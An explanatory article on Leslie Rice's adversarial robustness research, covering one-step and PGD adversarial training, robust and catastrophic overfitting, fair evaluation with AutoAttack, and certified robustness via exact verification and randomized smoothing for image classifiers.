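# Leslie Rice's adversarial training results and what they imply for AI safety

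## Adversarial robustness and Rice's work on it

Leslie Rice is a computer scientist whose published work mostly concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well a machine-learning model performs when someone alters its input to make it fail. The usual test case is an image classifier, which assigns a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often change the label by altering the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Training a network to resist adversarial examples is difficult, and so is checking that the training worked.

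As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, Rice co-wrote four papers on adversarial robustness between 2020 and 2022, all with J. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and the Bosch Center for AI. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), released in January 2020, showed that a network can learn robustness from a one-step attack that takes little compute and that most researchers had dismissed as too weak. It also identified "catastrophic overfitting", a sudden failure of such training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) followed a month later. It reported that robust training does harm if it runs too long, and that stopping early lets the original method match nearly all newer methods. Rice and Eric Wong, then also a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, are joint first authors of both papers.

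Rice is the first author of the third paper, *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a scale of robustness that runs from random alterations to the worst possible one. The last of the four, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), combined a ready-made image generator with a ready-made classifier to get provable robustness on a large share of test images. Rice, who had co-authors on all four papers, is fourth of six on this one; Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, both at Google at the time, are joint first.

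Rice has written more than these four papers. The publication index ML Anthology, in *Rice, Leslie*, also lists two workshop papers from 2021, one on certifying classifiers against adversarial patches and one on making already trained classifiers more robust. The page *Leslie Rice* on the bibliography site CSAuthors adds a 2023 PhD thesis, "Methods for robust training and evaluation of deep neural networks", and a paper on a different subject, *Generating Families of Practical Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*. For that paper, Huang, Rice and colleagues (2016) at the University of Texas at Austin built a program that writes fast matrix-multiplication code. If the site has matched the name to the right person, Rice worked on high-performance computing before robustness. Rice, Bair and Zhang (2021) also presented *Robustness between the worst and average case* in a talk at NeurIPS, a leading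 machine-learning conference, on December 6, 2021.

Wong and colleagues cite "safety and security focused applications" as a reason to want robust networks, but the papers are not about alignment, the problem of making capable AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. No public statement by Rice about AI safety is known either. Any link between the papers and alignment is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one to explore, because the papers bear on questions that anyone who tests an AI system for safety will face: whether a new defense beats a well-tuned old one, whether a defense can weaken during training without the people training it noticing, and what a proof adds to a passed test.

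### How small alterations add up

A toy model shows why tiny changes to an image can matter so much. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of color photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels. With three color values per pixel, that is 3,072 numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a linear model multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the picture "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The attacker may shift each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

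To push the score down, the attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. Each shift contributes only about 0.0003, but all of them pull in the same direction:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A picture with a score of 0.5, a "cat", now has a score of −0.46 and comes out as a "dog".

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical net change is 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The aimed change is about 55 times larger. In this model the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the picture and reaches about 388 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers. A classifier can therefore do well on noisy pictures and still fail on carefully altered ones.

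The sum above is only an illustration, since deep networks are not linear, but they are at least as easy to fool. Carlini and colleagues note that modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy against even exceptionally small alterations. Wong's *Research Statement* concludes that standard deep learning systems are "fundamentally unreliable", since two nearly identical inputs can get vastly different predictions. That may be too sweeping, because a model's reliability depends a good deal on whether anyone is searching for inputs that fool it. The near-zero accuracy is on inputs found by such a search, while one of the off-the-shelf classifiers that Carlini and colleagues used labels 97.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly.

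### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness has no definite meaning until it comes with a threat model, the set of alterations that the attacker is allowed to make. Writing δ for the alteration (one number for each number in the picture) and Δ for the allowed set, the most common choice is

Δ = all δ in which no single entry is larger than ε, up or down

The "maximum norm" or ℓ∞ threat model limits the size of each entry of δ to at most ε, called the radius. The toy attacker above used this model with ε = 8/255. The other common threat model, ℓ2, limits the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Wong and colleagues study ℓ∞, Carlini and colleagues study ℓ2, and Rice and colleagues study both.

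The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits are easy to confuse, but each allows changes that the other forbids. Shifting every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the most the ℓ∞ limit allows, gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, far outside an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single number by half of the brightness range, which is far more than 8/255. Robustness under one limit is therefore weak evidence of robustness under the other, even for the same network.

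As Carlini and colleagues explain, the definition also relies on the alteration being imperceptible and therefore leaving the true label unchanged. At a large enough radius, this assumption fails, and a "wrong" answer may be a fair description of the altered picture. Robustness within Δ also doesn't guarantee robustness to alterations outside it. For example, a small rotation of a photograph can change nearly every pixel value by more than 8/255, although no person would call the result a different picture.

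### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its loss small on the training pictures. The loss is a number that is low when the network puts high probability on the correct label and high when it does not. Adversarial training asks for more. It looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done as much damage as the threat model allows:

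minimize over θ: the sum over i of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for a training picture, yᵢ for its correct label, f for the network and ℓ for the loss. The inner maximization finds the worst alteration of each picture, and the outer minimization finds weights that keep the loss low on the altered pictures. Both 2020 papers start from this objective.

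In the toy linear model, the inner problem has an exact solution, which is to shift every number by the full ε in the direction set by its weight. For a deep network, the loss rises and falls irregularly as the picture changes, so nobody can compute the exact maximum in a reasonable time. Adversarial training therefore uses an attack instead. For each batch of pictures, the training program runs the attack, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting pictures. The network learns to resist this particular attack, but the experimenter has to test whether it also learns to resist other attacks within Δ. Much of Rice's work with Wong is about cases where the answer changes during training.

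### One step or many

The simplest attack in use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It begins by computing the loss on the original picture. Then it computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the picture, that is, how fast the loss would rise if each of the 3,072 numbers went up a little. (Training computes a gradient too, but with respect to the weights.) FGSM throws away the size of each entry, keeps only its sign, and moves every number by the full radius in that direction:

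δ = ε · sign( gradient of ℓ( f(x), y ) with respect to x )

This finds the worst alteration exactly on a linear model but may miss it on a deep network. The gradient describes the loss only near the original picture, and a full step of 8/255 can move the picture far enough that the loss behaves differently.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking smaller steps and looking again after each one. Wong and colleagues set it out as a short loop:

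1. Start with δ = 0, or with a random alteration inside the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered picture x + δ.
3. Move each entry of δ by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Cut any entry that has gone past ε or −ε back to that limit. (This is the "projection".)
5. Go back to the second step, for N steps in all.

With a radius of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, an entry that starts at zero reaches the limit after four steps if its gradient keeps the same sign. If the sign flips on the way, the entry turns back, which can't happen in FGSM because it takes only one step. The loop can still get stuck at a poor solution, so experimenters often run it several times from different random starts and count the picture as fooled if any run succeeds. Wong and colleagues evaluated their networks with 50 steps and 10 restarts, or 500 gradient computations per picture.

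That is practical in a final test but very slow during training. *Fast is better than free* estimates that adversarial training with N steps of PGD is typically N times slower than ordinary training, and earlier researchers had reported 80 hours for one CIFAR-10 network. Training with a single FGSM step takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Goodfellow's group had used FGSM for training from the beginning, but multi-step attacks defeated the resulting networks, and researchers moved on to PGD. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues established PGD training as the standard defense in 2017. Most competing defenses had failed by 2020, when Wong and colleagues wrote that PGD training had held up.

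### What an attack can prove, and what it cannot

Rice and colleagues list several of those competitors. Some defenses altered the image before classifying it, some tried to detect adversarial examples, and some used special training methods. Many had good reported results against the attacks of their day but later failed against stronger ones. A large group depended on what researchers call obfuscated gradients. These defenses made the gradient useless for guiding an attack, so attacks that followed it failed, but attackers could still find adversarial examples by searching differently.

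Such mistakes can only overstate robustness, as long as the attack respects the radius. For a given network, set of test pictures and threat model, the true robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly under every allowed alteration. An attack tries only some of those alterations. Any picture that the network labels correctly under all of them will survive the attack, but a picture that survives the attack may still be mislabeled under an alteration it missed. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as the true figure.

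A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof that no alteration within the radius changes the network's answer on a particular picture. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. All of these pictures are truly robust, but others may be robust as well without any available method being able to prove it. Together the two arguments give

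certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any given attack

Suppose a network labels 550 of 1,000 test pictures correctly under PGD, and a proof shows that 300 of those have no adversarial example. Its true robust accuracy on the test set is then between 30% and 55%. For the other 250, the attack found no adversarial example, but no proof rules one out. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof can raise the lower bound.

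Every attack result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, so two results are comparable only if the attacks were equally strong. Wong and colleagues report 46.06% robust accuracy for their best one-step training on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.33% for a rival method. The second figure came from that method's own paper, which used a different network and 20 attack steps, while Wong's group used 50. It is therefore the looser limit and might drop under the stronger attack. Lecture notes on robust learning from the University of Pennsylvania, where Wong now teaches, give the practical rule that the attack used in training only has to be strong enough, while the one used for evaluation has to be very strong.

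The inequality also requires that both ends refer to the same system and the same threat model. The certificates of Carlini and colleagues apply to a classifier that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each picture, and they cover perturbations of limited Euclidean length. They therefore give no lower bound on the accuracy of an ordinary network facing PGD in the maximum norm. Even when both numbers describe the same system, they can differ widely. In 2020 Wong and colleagues observed that the guarantees of certified defenses did not match the robustness that adversarially trained networks showed in tests. Either weak proofs or weak attacks could produce such a gap.

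## Why early stopping erased the gains of newer defenses

How robust a network looks in a test depends on both the attack and when its training stopped. The stopping point hardly matters in ordinary deep learning, because accuracy on new pictures usually holds steady or keeps improving even after a network has memorized its training pictures. Engineers therefore tend to train for as long as they can. Many researchers did the same in adversarial training, and in February 2020 Rice and colleagues measured how much this reduced robustness.

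### Robust overfitting

The group first repeated the standard PGD training experiment on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255 and a 10-step attack. They trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images, and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs.

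Rice and colleagues call this drop robust overfitting. As training continues, the network gets better at resisting attacks on the pictures it trains on and worse at resisting the same attacks on new ones. The figures people usually watch during training don't show this drop. Robust accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising, and in this run clean accuracy on the test pictures rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, while robust accuracy on them fell by 8.2 points. The drop is too large to be noise, since results varied by only about 0.4 points over the last five epochs.

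Robust accuracy also fell on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes (from 28.1% to 21.4%), and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (from 61.0% to 54.4%). Under the ℓ2 threat model, the fall on CIFAR-10 was milder, from 71.6% to 68.9%. The largest fall in the maximum norm was on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, where robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255 went from 37.3% to 14.5%. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret than the others because the group continued training a released model instead of starting afresh, the final figure varied by about 9 points between epochs, and accuracy on unattacked images also fell, from 63.0% to 49.5%.

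Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaks right after a cut in the learning rate, so the schedule was an obvious possible cause of the decline that follows. The group tried several more gradual schedules. With each one, robust accuracy still peaked and then declined, though more smoothly, and the peak was lower than with the abrupt cut.

### The comparison with TRADES

The most important rival at the time was TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. TRADES trains on the original images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's prediction. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%, which researchers generally took to be a substantial advance over PGD training. But the public TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops training at epoch 76, almost exactly when robustness peaks.

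To separate the method from the stopping, Rice and colleagues ran both methods to the end and also recorded the best checkpoint (saved copy of the network) along the way. These are the robust accuracies under their own 10-step attack:

| | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

When both methods stop at their best checkpoint, PGD training beats TRADES by 1.8 points. When both run to the end, TRADES leads by 0.8. Early stopping makes a larger difference than the choice of method here, improving TRADES by 5.6 points and PGD training by 8.2. Comparing early-stopped TRADES with fully trained PGD therefore makes TRADES look much better, but 5.6 points of its 6.4-point lead come from early stopping.

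The paper reports results from two attacks, which makes it easy to misread. On the 20-step attack from the TRADES code, PGD training with early stopping scores 57.7%, against the published 56.6% for TRADES. The group's own attack uses fewer steps but is slightly stronger, and it lowers the early-stopping score to 56.8%. In the introduction, the group compares this 56.8% with the published 56.6% as if both came from the same attack, which makes the lead look like 0.2 points instead of 1.1.

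The group picked the "best checkpoints" by their accuracy on the test pictures, which could have inflated the reported figures. To check how much, they trained a smaller network with 1,000 training pictures held back, and used only those to decide when to stop. The chosen checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint they would have picked using the test set, so stopping without using the test set lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

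### Other cures for overfitting

Early stopping is an old and rather crude remedy, so Rice and colleagues also tried the usual alternatives on the same small network. Weight penalties discourage large weights, based on either their absolute size (ℓ1) or their square (ℓ2, or weight decay). Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training picture, and mixup blends two pictures and their labels. The last method adds 500,000 unlabeled pictures from another collection after an ordinary classifier guesses their labels.

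| Method | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out pictures | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra unlabeled pictures | 52.9% | 59.8% |

(For early stopping, the first column shows the checkpoint that the held-out pictures selected. The paper's appendix gives 48.6% instead of 44.8% for the ℓ2 penalty at the end of training, which changes nothing in the comparison.)

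None of the penalties or image augmentations matched early stopping when training ran to the end, and combining them with early stopping gained at most 0.4 points. They didn't prevent robust overfitting at low strength, and although strong weight penalties did, the network then performed equally badly on training and test images. Only extra training images made a real difference, and they still needed early stopping because robust accuracy in that run varied by almost 10 points even late in training.

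Double descent cannot explain robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test error often falls as networks get larger, then rises, then falls again. Longer training also lets a network fit its data more closely, so the loss of robustness might have been the middle stretch of such a curve, which a larger network would get past. The group tested this by training networks of many widths. Double descent did appear as width increased, and a network twice as wide as the standard one did better both at its peak (58.2%) and at the end of training (51.2%). But robustness fell between the peak and the end at every width, so training longer did not have the same effect as making the network larger.

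### Were "virtually all" gains illusory?

Rice and colleagues claim in their abstract that early stopping can match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on adversarial training. They name four such improvements: TRADES, logit pairing, feature denoising and ME-Net, which is based on matrix estimation. In the main text, however, they compare early stopping directly only with TRADES. That is weak support for "virtually all", even though TRADES was considered the strongest of the four.

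Broader evidence came within weeks, when *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defense. A defense fails on a picture if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer, and one searches at random without using gradients.

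The variety of attacks in AutoAttack matters because plain PGD can fail for trivial reasons. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with nothing to follow. Dividing all the network's output scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing the network's answers. One of AutoAttack's PGD versions uses a loss that this scaling doesn't affect. On one network, the version with the usual loss left robust accuracy at 79.67%, while the full set of attacks cut it to 40.22%.

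Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models, not counting randomized ones. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points in 13 of them and by more than 30 in eight. The early-stopped PGD model from Rice's group went from a reported 58% to 53.42%, TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08% at a slightly smaller radius, and the original PGD model from Mądry's group from 47.04% to 44.04%. Some models that had seemed far ahead fell much further, one of them from 66.9% to 26.93%. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at a radius of 8/255, only three beat early-stopped PGD training, and all three had used additional data or pretraining. In a separate test of randomized defenses, ME-Net dropped from 52.8% to 26.3%, so it had no real gain for early stopping to match.

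The claim that early stopping erased the gains of newer defenses was close to right for methods that used only CIFAR-10's training images, though most of the evidence came from Croce and Hein. Rice's group reported no comparable experiment for logit pairing or feature denoising.

AutoAttack became the standard test for a public leaderboard, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) describe in *RobustBench*. The organizers run the evaluation themselves and exclude defenses that make standard attacks unreliable, such as randomized classifiers. They also flag a model if the random search fools it on noticeably more pictures than the gradient attacks do, which suggests the gradients are misleading. One flagged model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% but scored 18.5% under AutoAttack. A longer random search then lowered its score to 7.4%, so AutoAttack can overestimate robustness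 too. In 2021 the best entries were still variants of PGD training and TRADES, with additions such as extra data, early stopping and weight averaging.

### Equal stopping is not enough

A leaderboard holds the attack constant, but the networks on it still differ in size, data and training settings. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), Pang, Yang and colleagues reviewed the settings of more than twenty adversarial training methods and found them highly inconsistent. They also noticed that the PGD result from Rice's group was well above Mądry's even without early stopping, so something else had to be contributing.

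Much of the difference came from weight decay, which researchers had been setting to 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, largely out of habit. For PGD training with early stopping on one network design, Pang and colleagues measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.43%, 48.72% and 52.19% at these three values. Clean accuracy stayed at about 86%, so the effect wasn't visible there. Rice's group had also varied weight decay, but they tried nothing below 0.0005, so they didn't see that smaller values reduced robust accuracy.

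Early stopping exposed one unfair comparison with TRADES, but the new comparison was probably unfair too, because Rice's group trained PGD with a weight decay of 0.0005 and ran TRADES from its public code, which uses 0.0002. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, PGD training also wins with those mismatched settings, by 52.19% to 50.94% in robust accuracy. When both methods use 0.0005, TRADES leads by 53.83% to 52.19%, and when both use 0.0002, it leads by 50.94% to 48.72%. So TRADES does seem to be slightly more robust, though its clean accuracy is about two points lower.

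A difference in results between two defenses is therefore evidence about the defenses themselves only if both were tuned equally carefully and had the same stopping rule, data and attack. Few of the gains published before 2020 met that standard. Still, several later defenses clearly improve on PGD training.

### Gains that held up

One of the first gains came from image alterations that Rice's group had found useless. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal et al., 2021) combined them with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it for the final classifier. The most effective alteration was CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another. On its own, CutMix reached about the same peak as ordinary training, consistent with Rice's results. With averaging, it beat the averaged baseline by about 3 points,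 and the best network in the paper reached 60.07% without outside data.

They argue that averaging works best over many networks that are equally good but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting adds progressively worse networks to the average, and CutMix prevents that decline. The earlier negative result held for each technique alone or with early stopping, but it didn't cover CutMix combined with averaging.

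Adding training data helped even more. An earlier version of the work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), had already reached 64.20% by adding pictures from generative models, again without outside data. Extra pictures also seem to remove robust overfitting, the problem that made early stopping necessary. It disappeared completely when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 pictures with guessed labels.

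This suggests that the main cause is a shortage of data, though we still lack a full explanation. In the 200-epoch runs of 2020, the network saw each training picture 200 times, with small random crops and flips. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that large networks can fit their adversarial training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the data are clean enough and the classes well separated. The proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that ordinary training will find them, and the theory still predicts some gap between robustness on training data and on new data.

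Later groups used much more data and larger training runs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes training hundreds of networks to learn how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of generated images. They found that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, a network less than a third the size scored about a point higher, another gain from tuning alone. Their largest run used 300 million different generated images and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

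The highest published figure appears to be 74.97%, from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). That is more than 21 points above the stopped PGD model of 2020, on the same test set, at the same radius and under the same attacks. The group trained a vision transformer, a network design that had done poorly on small datasets, with the TRADES loss and 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. Their own controls suggest that most of the gain came from scale rather than from the design, which the title credits. After 2,000 epochs, their smaller transformer scored 71.31%, against 70.69% for an older convolutional network with three times as many parameters. The other 3.7 points came from a larger transformer and five times as much training.

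Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping. With this much data, longer training made their networks more robust, the reverse of what happened in 2020. They also varied the share of generated pictures and found that robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% when no pictures were generated to 73.77% when nine in ten were. Without early stopping, the run with no generated pictures had no protection against robust overfitting, so its score may understate the robustness achievable with CIFAR-10 alone, and the 17-point difference may overstate what the generated pictures added.

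The public ranking, RobustBench, is out of date. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the Bartoldson network first there for CIFAR-10, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models there at this radius, none published after 2024. Work on generated data continues in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), where networks that also learn from a diffusion model's internal representations have higher clean and robust accuracy than networks that use only its images.

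Scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Part of the gap may also come from errors in the test. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that the best network got wrong, and the team judged that 727 of them no longer clearly showed what their label said. Some looked like a different animal. The threat model assumes that alterations of up to 8/255 leave the true label unchanged. The study is small, but it suggests that this assumption fails for about 7% of the test set. On the rest of the test set, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

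## How cheap training fails unnoticed, and what a certificate adds

Early stopping made PGD training a strong baseline, but each run was still slow. In January 2020, Wong and colleagues had tried to make robust training faster by returning to FGSM. Their version works, but small changes to it produce a network with no robustness, even though the usual training log looks normal.

### One step from a random start

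The method first shifts every number in the picture by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255. It then takes a single FGSM step of 10/255 and cuts any total shift larger than 8/255 back to 8/255. Suppose raising a number would raise the loss. If its random shift was −5/255, the step brings the shift to 5/255. If its random shift was 1/255, the step brings it to 11/255, and the method cuts it to 8/255. Numbers end up shifted by between 2/255 and 8/255 in the direction that raises the loss, whereas plain FGSM always shifts them by exactly 8/255.

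Training this way reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 6 minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with more than 80 hours for the PGD code from Mądry's group. Wong and colleagues also used a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that allows much shorter runs, and these changes account for most of the speedup. With the same changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step FGSM attack itself made training less than three times faster.

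Somewhat longer runs gave these results under a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

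### Why the training attack hides the collapse

The two networks with no robustness have normal clean accuracy, and one of them has the highest in the table. Their failure is catastrophic overfitting, which happens suddenly, partway through a training run that had been going well.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one such collapse in plain FGSM training. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measures accuracy only under FGSM, the training attack, would conclude that the network had become twice as robust.

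In a collapsed network, the loss curves so sharply around each picture that the gradient there poorly predicts the loss a full step away. The FGSM step therefore produces a harmless alteration, and the network effectively trains on easy pictures. PGD can still find the damaging alterations, which Wong and colleagues found tend to lie part of the way to the limit, where a full FGSM step never lands.

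The training loss gives no warning either. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights many times per epoch and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Over one interval of 100 batches, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also blended the collapsed weights with a running average of earlier weights that was still robust. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed about 70% of the robustness, so minimizing that loss does little to restore robustness.

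Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped because it exposes the network to alterations throughout the allowed set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every number forced to exactly plus or minus 8/255. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety isn't essential. They argue instead that the random start makes the alteration shorter on average, which keeps FGSM's straight-line estimate of the loss accurate. For radius ε and step α, the typical (root-mean-square) shift per number is

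√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With a radius of 8/255, a step of 10/255 gives a perturbation length of about 7.1/255. A step of 16/255 gives the full 8/255, as plain FGSM does, and these two settings are the ones that collapsed. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% with early stopping, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. This is good evidence that length matters, but researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. Pan describes a drift of the weights, while *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a hidden trigger.

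### How strong a check has to be

Catastrophic overfitting is easy to detect once someone looks for it. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. With this check, both settings that had failed reached useful robust accuracies, 38.86% for the zero start and 40.38% for the 16/255 step. Clean accuracy was only about 71%, because training had ended early.

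A slightly weaker check would have missed the collapse. In Pan's experiments, a three-step attack showed robust accuracy rising to 86% after the collapse. Its steps were 2/255 each, so it could not reach the perturbation limit of 8/255. In another run, robust accuracy at the end of training was still 59.2% under a ten-step attack on held-out pictures, but only 7.57% under AutoAttack on the test set. The only odd sign was a clean accuracy of 92.6%, about 12 points higher than in runs that did not collapse.

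Robust overfitting requires a different check from catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts the gradual decline of robust overfitting with the sudden drop of catastrophic overfitting, but the choice of test depends on where each failure appears. A network with catastrophic overfitting fails on its own training images under a stronger attack, while robust overfitting can be detected only on held-out data. It is therefore sensible to test routinely with a strong attack on held-out images, which can catch both.

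### Is one step as good as many?

Wong and colleagues say in their abstract that FGSM training with a random start is "as effective as PGD-based training". Its robust accuracy of 46.06% matches the 45.80% that Mądry's group had published, but their own PGD run, with the same modern training techniques, reached 50.69%. FGSM training was nearly six times faster but 4.6 points less robust. A month later, the same three researchers criticized comparisons with poorly tuned baselines.

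The claim is weaker still at larger radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the recommended settings work up to a radius of 9/255 but give 0% at 10/255. At 16/255, the one-step method reached 22.24% with early stopping to keep it from failing, against 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. The claim holds up better on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where the two methods scored 88.77% and 89.90%. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared their method only with another low-compute method.

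Newer one-step methods nearly match PGD training at 8/255. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same small network, the same settings and no outside data. The 2020 method averaged 43.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs, which suggests it is still unstable. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49%. LIET, a one-step method from 2025, reached 49.99% in 37% of the time.

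Some of the fast methods are still unreliable. One, ELLE, averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Pan's own method, from November 2026, has the highest AutoAttack score of the fast methods, 50.45%, and takes about half as long as PGD training. It resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out pictures falls more than 8 points below its best. Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed. With a 10-point threshold, one run that would have finished at 50.61% ended at 7.94%. None of the four runs with the 8-point threshold collapsed, but Pan calculates that the failure rate could still be as high as 53%.

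### Exact verification

All of these checks are attacks, so they only put an upper limit on robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues expected readers to doubt a defense trained on such a weak attack, and they computed the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks.

In networks of this kind, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active and zero units, the whole network is linear, and a solver can find the worst alteration exactly. Mixed-integer linear programming searches over the patterns and rules out large groups of them at once. At a radius of 0.1, the FGSM-trained network had a true robust accuracy of 96.8% and the PGD-trained one 96.7%. Their measured accuracies under PGD attacks were 97.53% and 97.66%, which overestimated robustness by less than a percentage point.

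The networks were trained for a radius of 0.3, but at that radius the problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time, as it was for any network trained on a harder dataset. The number of possible patterns doubles with each added unit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had scaled beyond about 100,000 units, and that methods had reached that size only on networks whose training had limited what they could learn.

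### A proof from noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by proving a guarantee for a new classifier built from an existing one. Their method, randomized smoothing, runs any "base" classifier on many copies of the picture, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. The proof depends only on how often the base classifier gives each label, not on how that classifier works.

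Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any alteration of Euclidean length less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Suppose the noise level is 0.5 and at least 90% of noisy copies are classified as "cat". No other label can have more than 10%, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The certified radius is then 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

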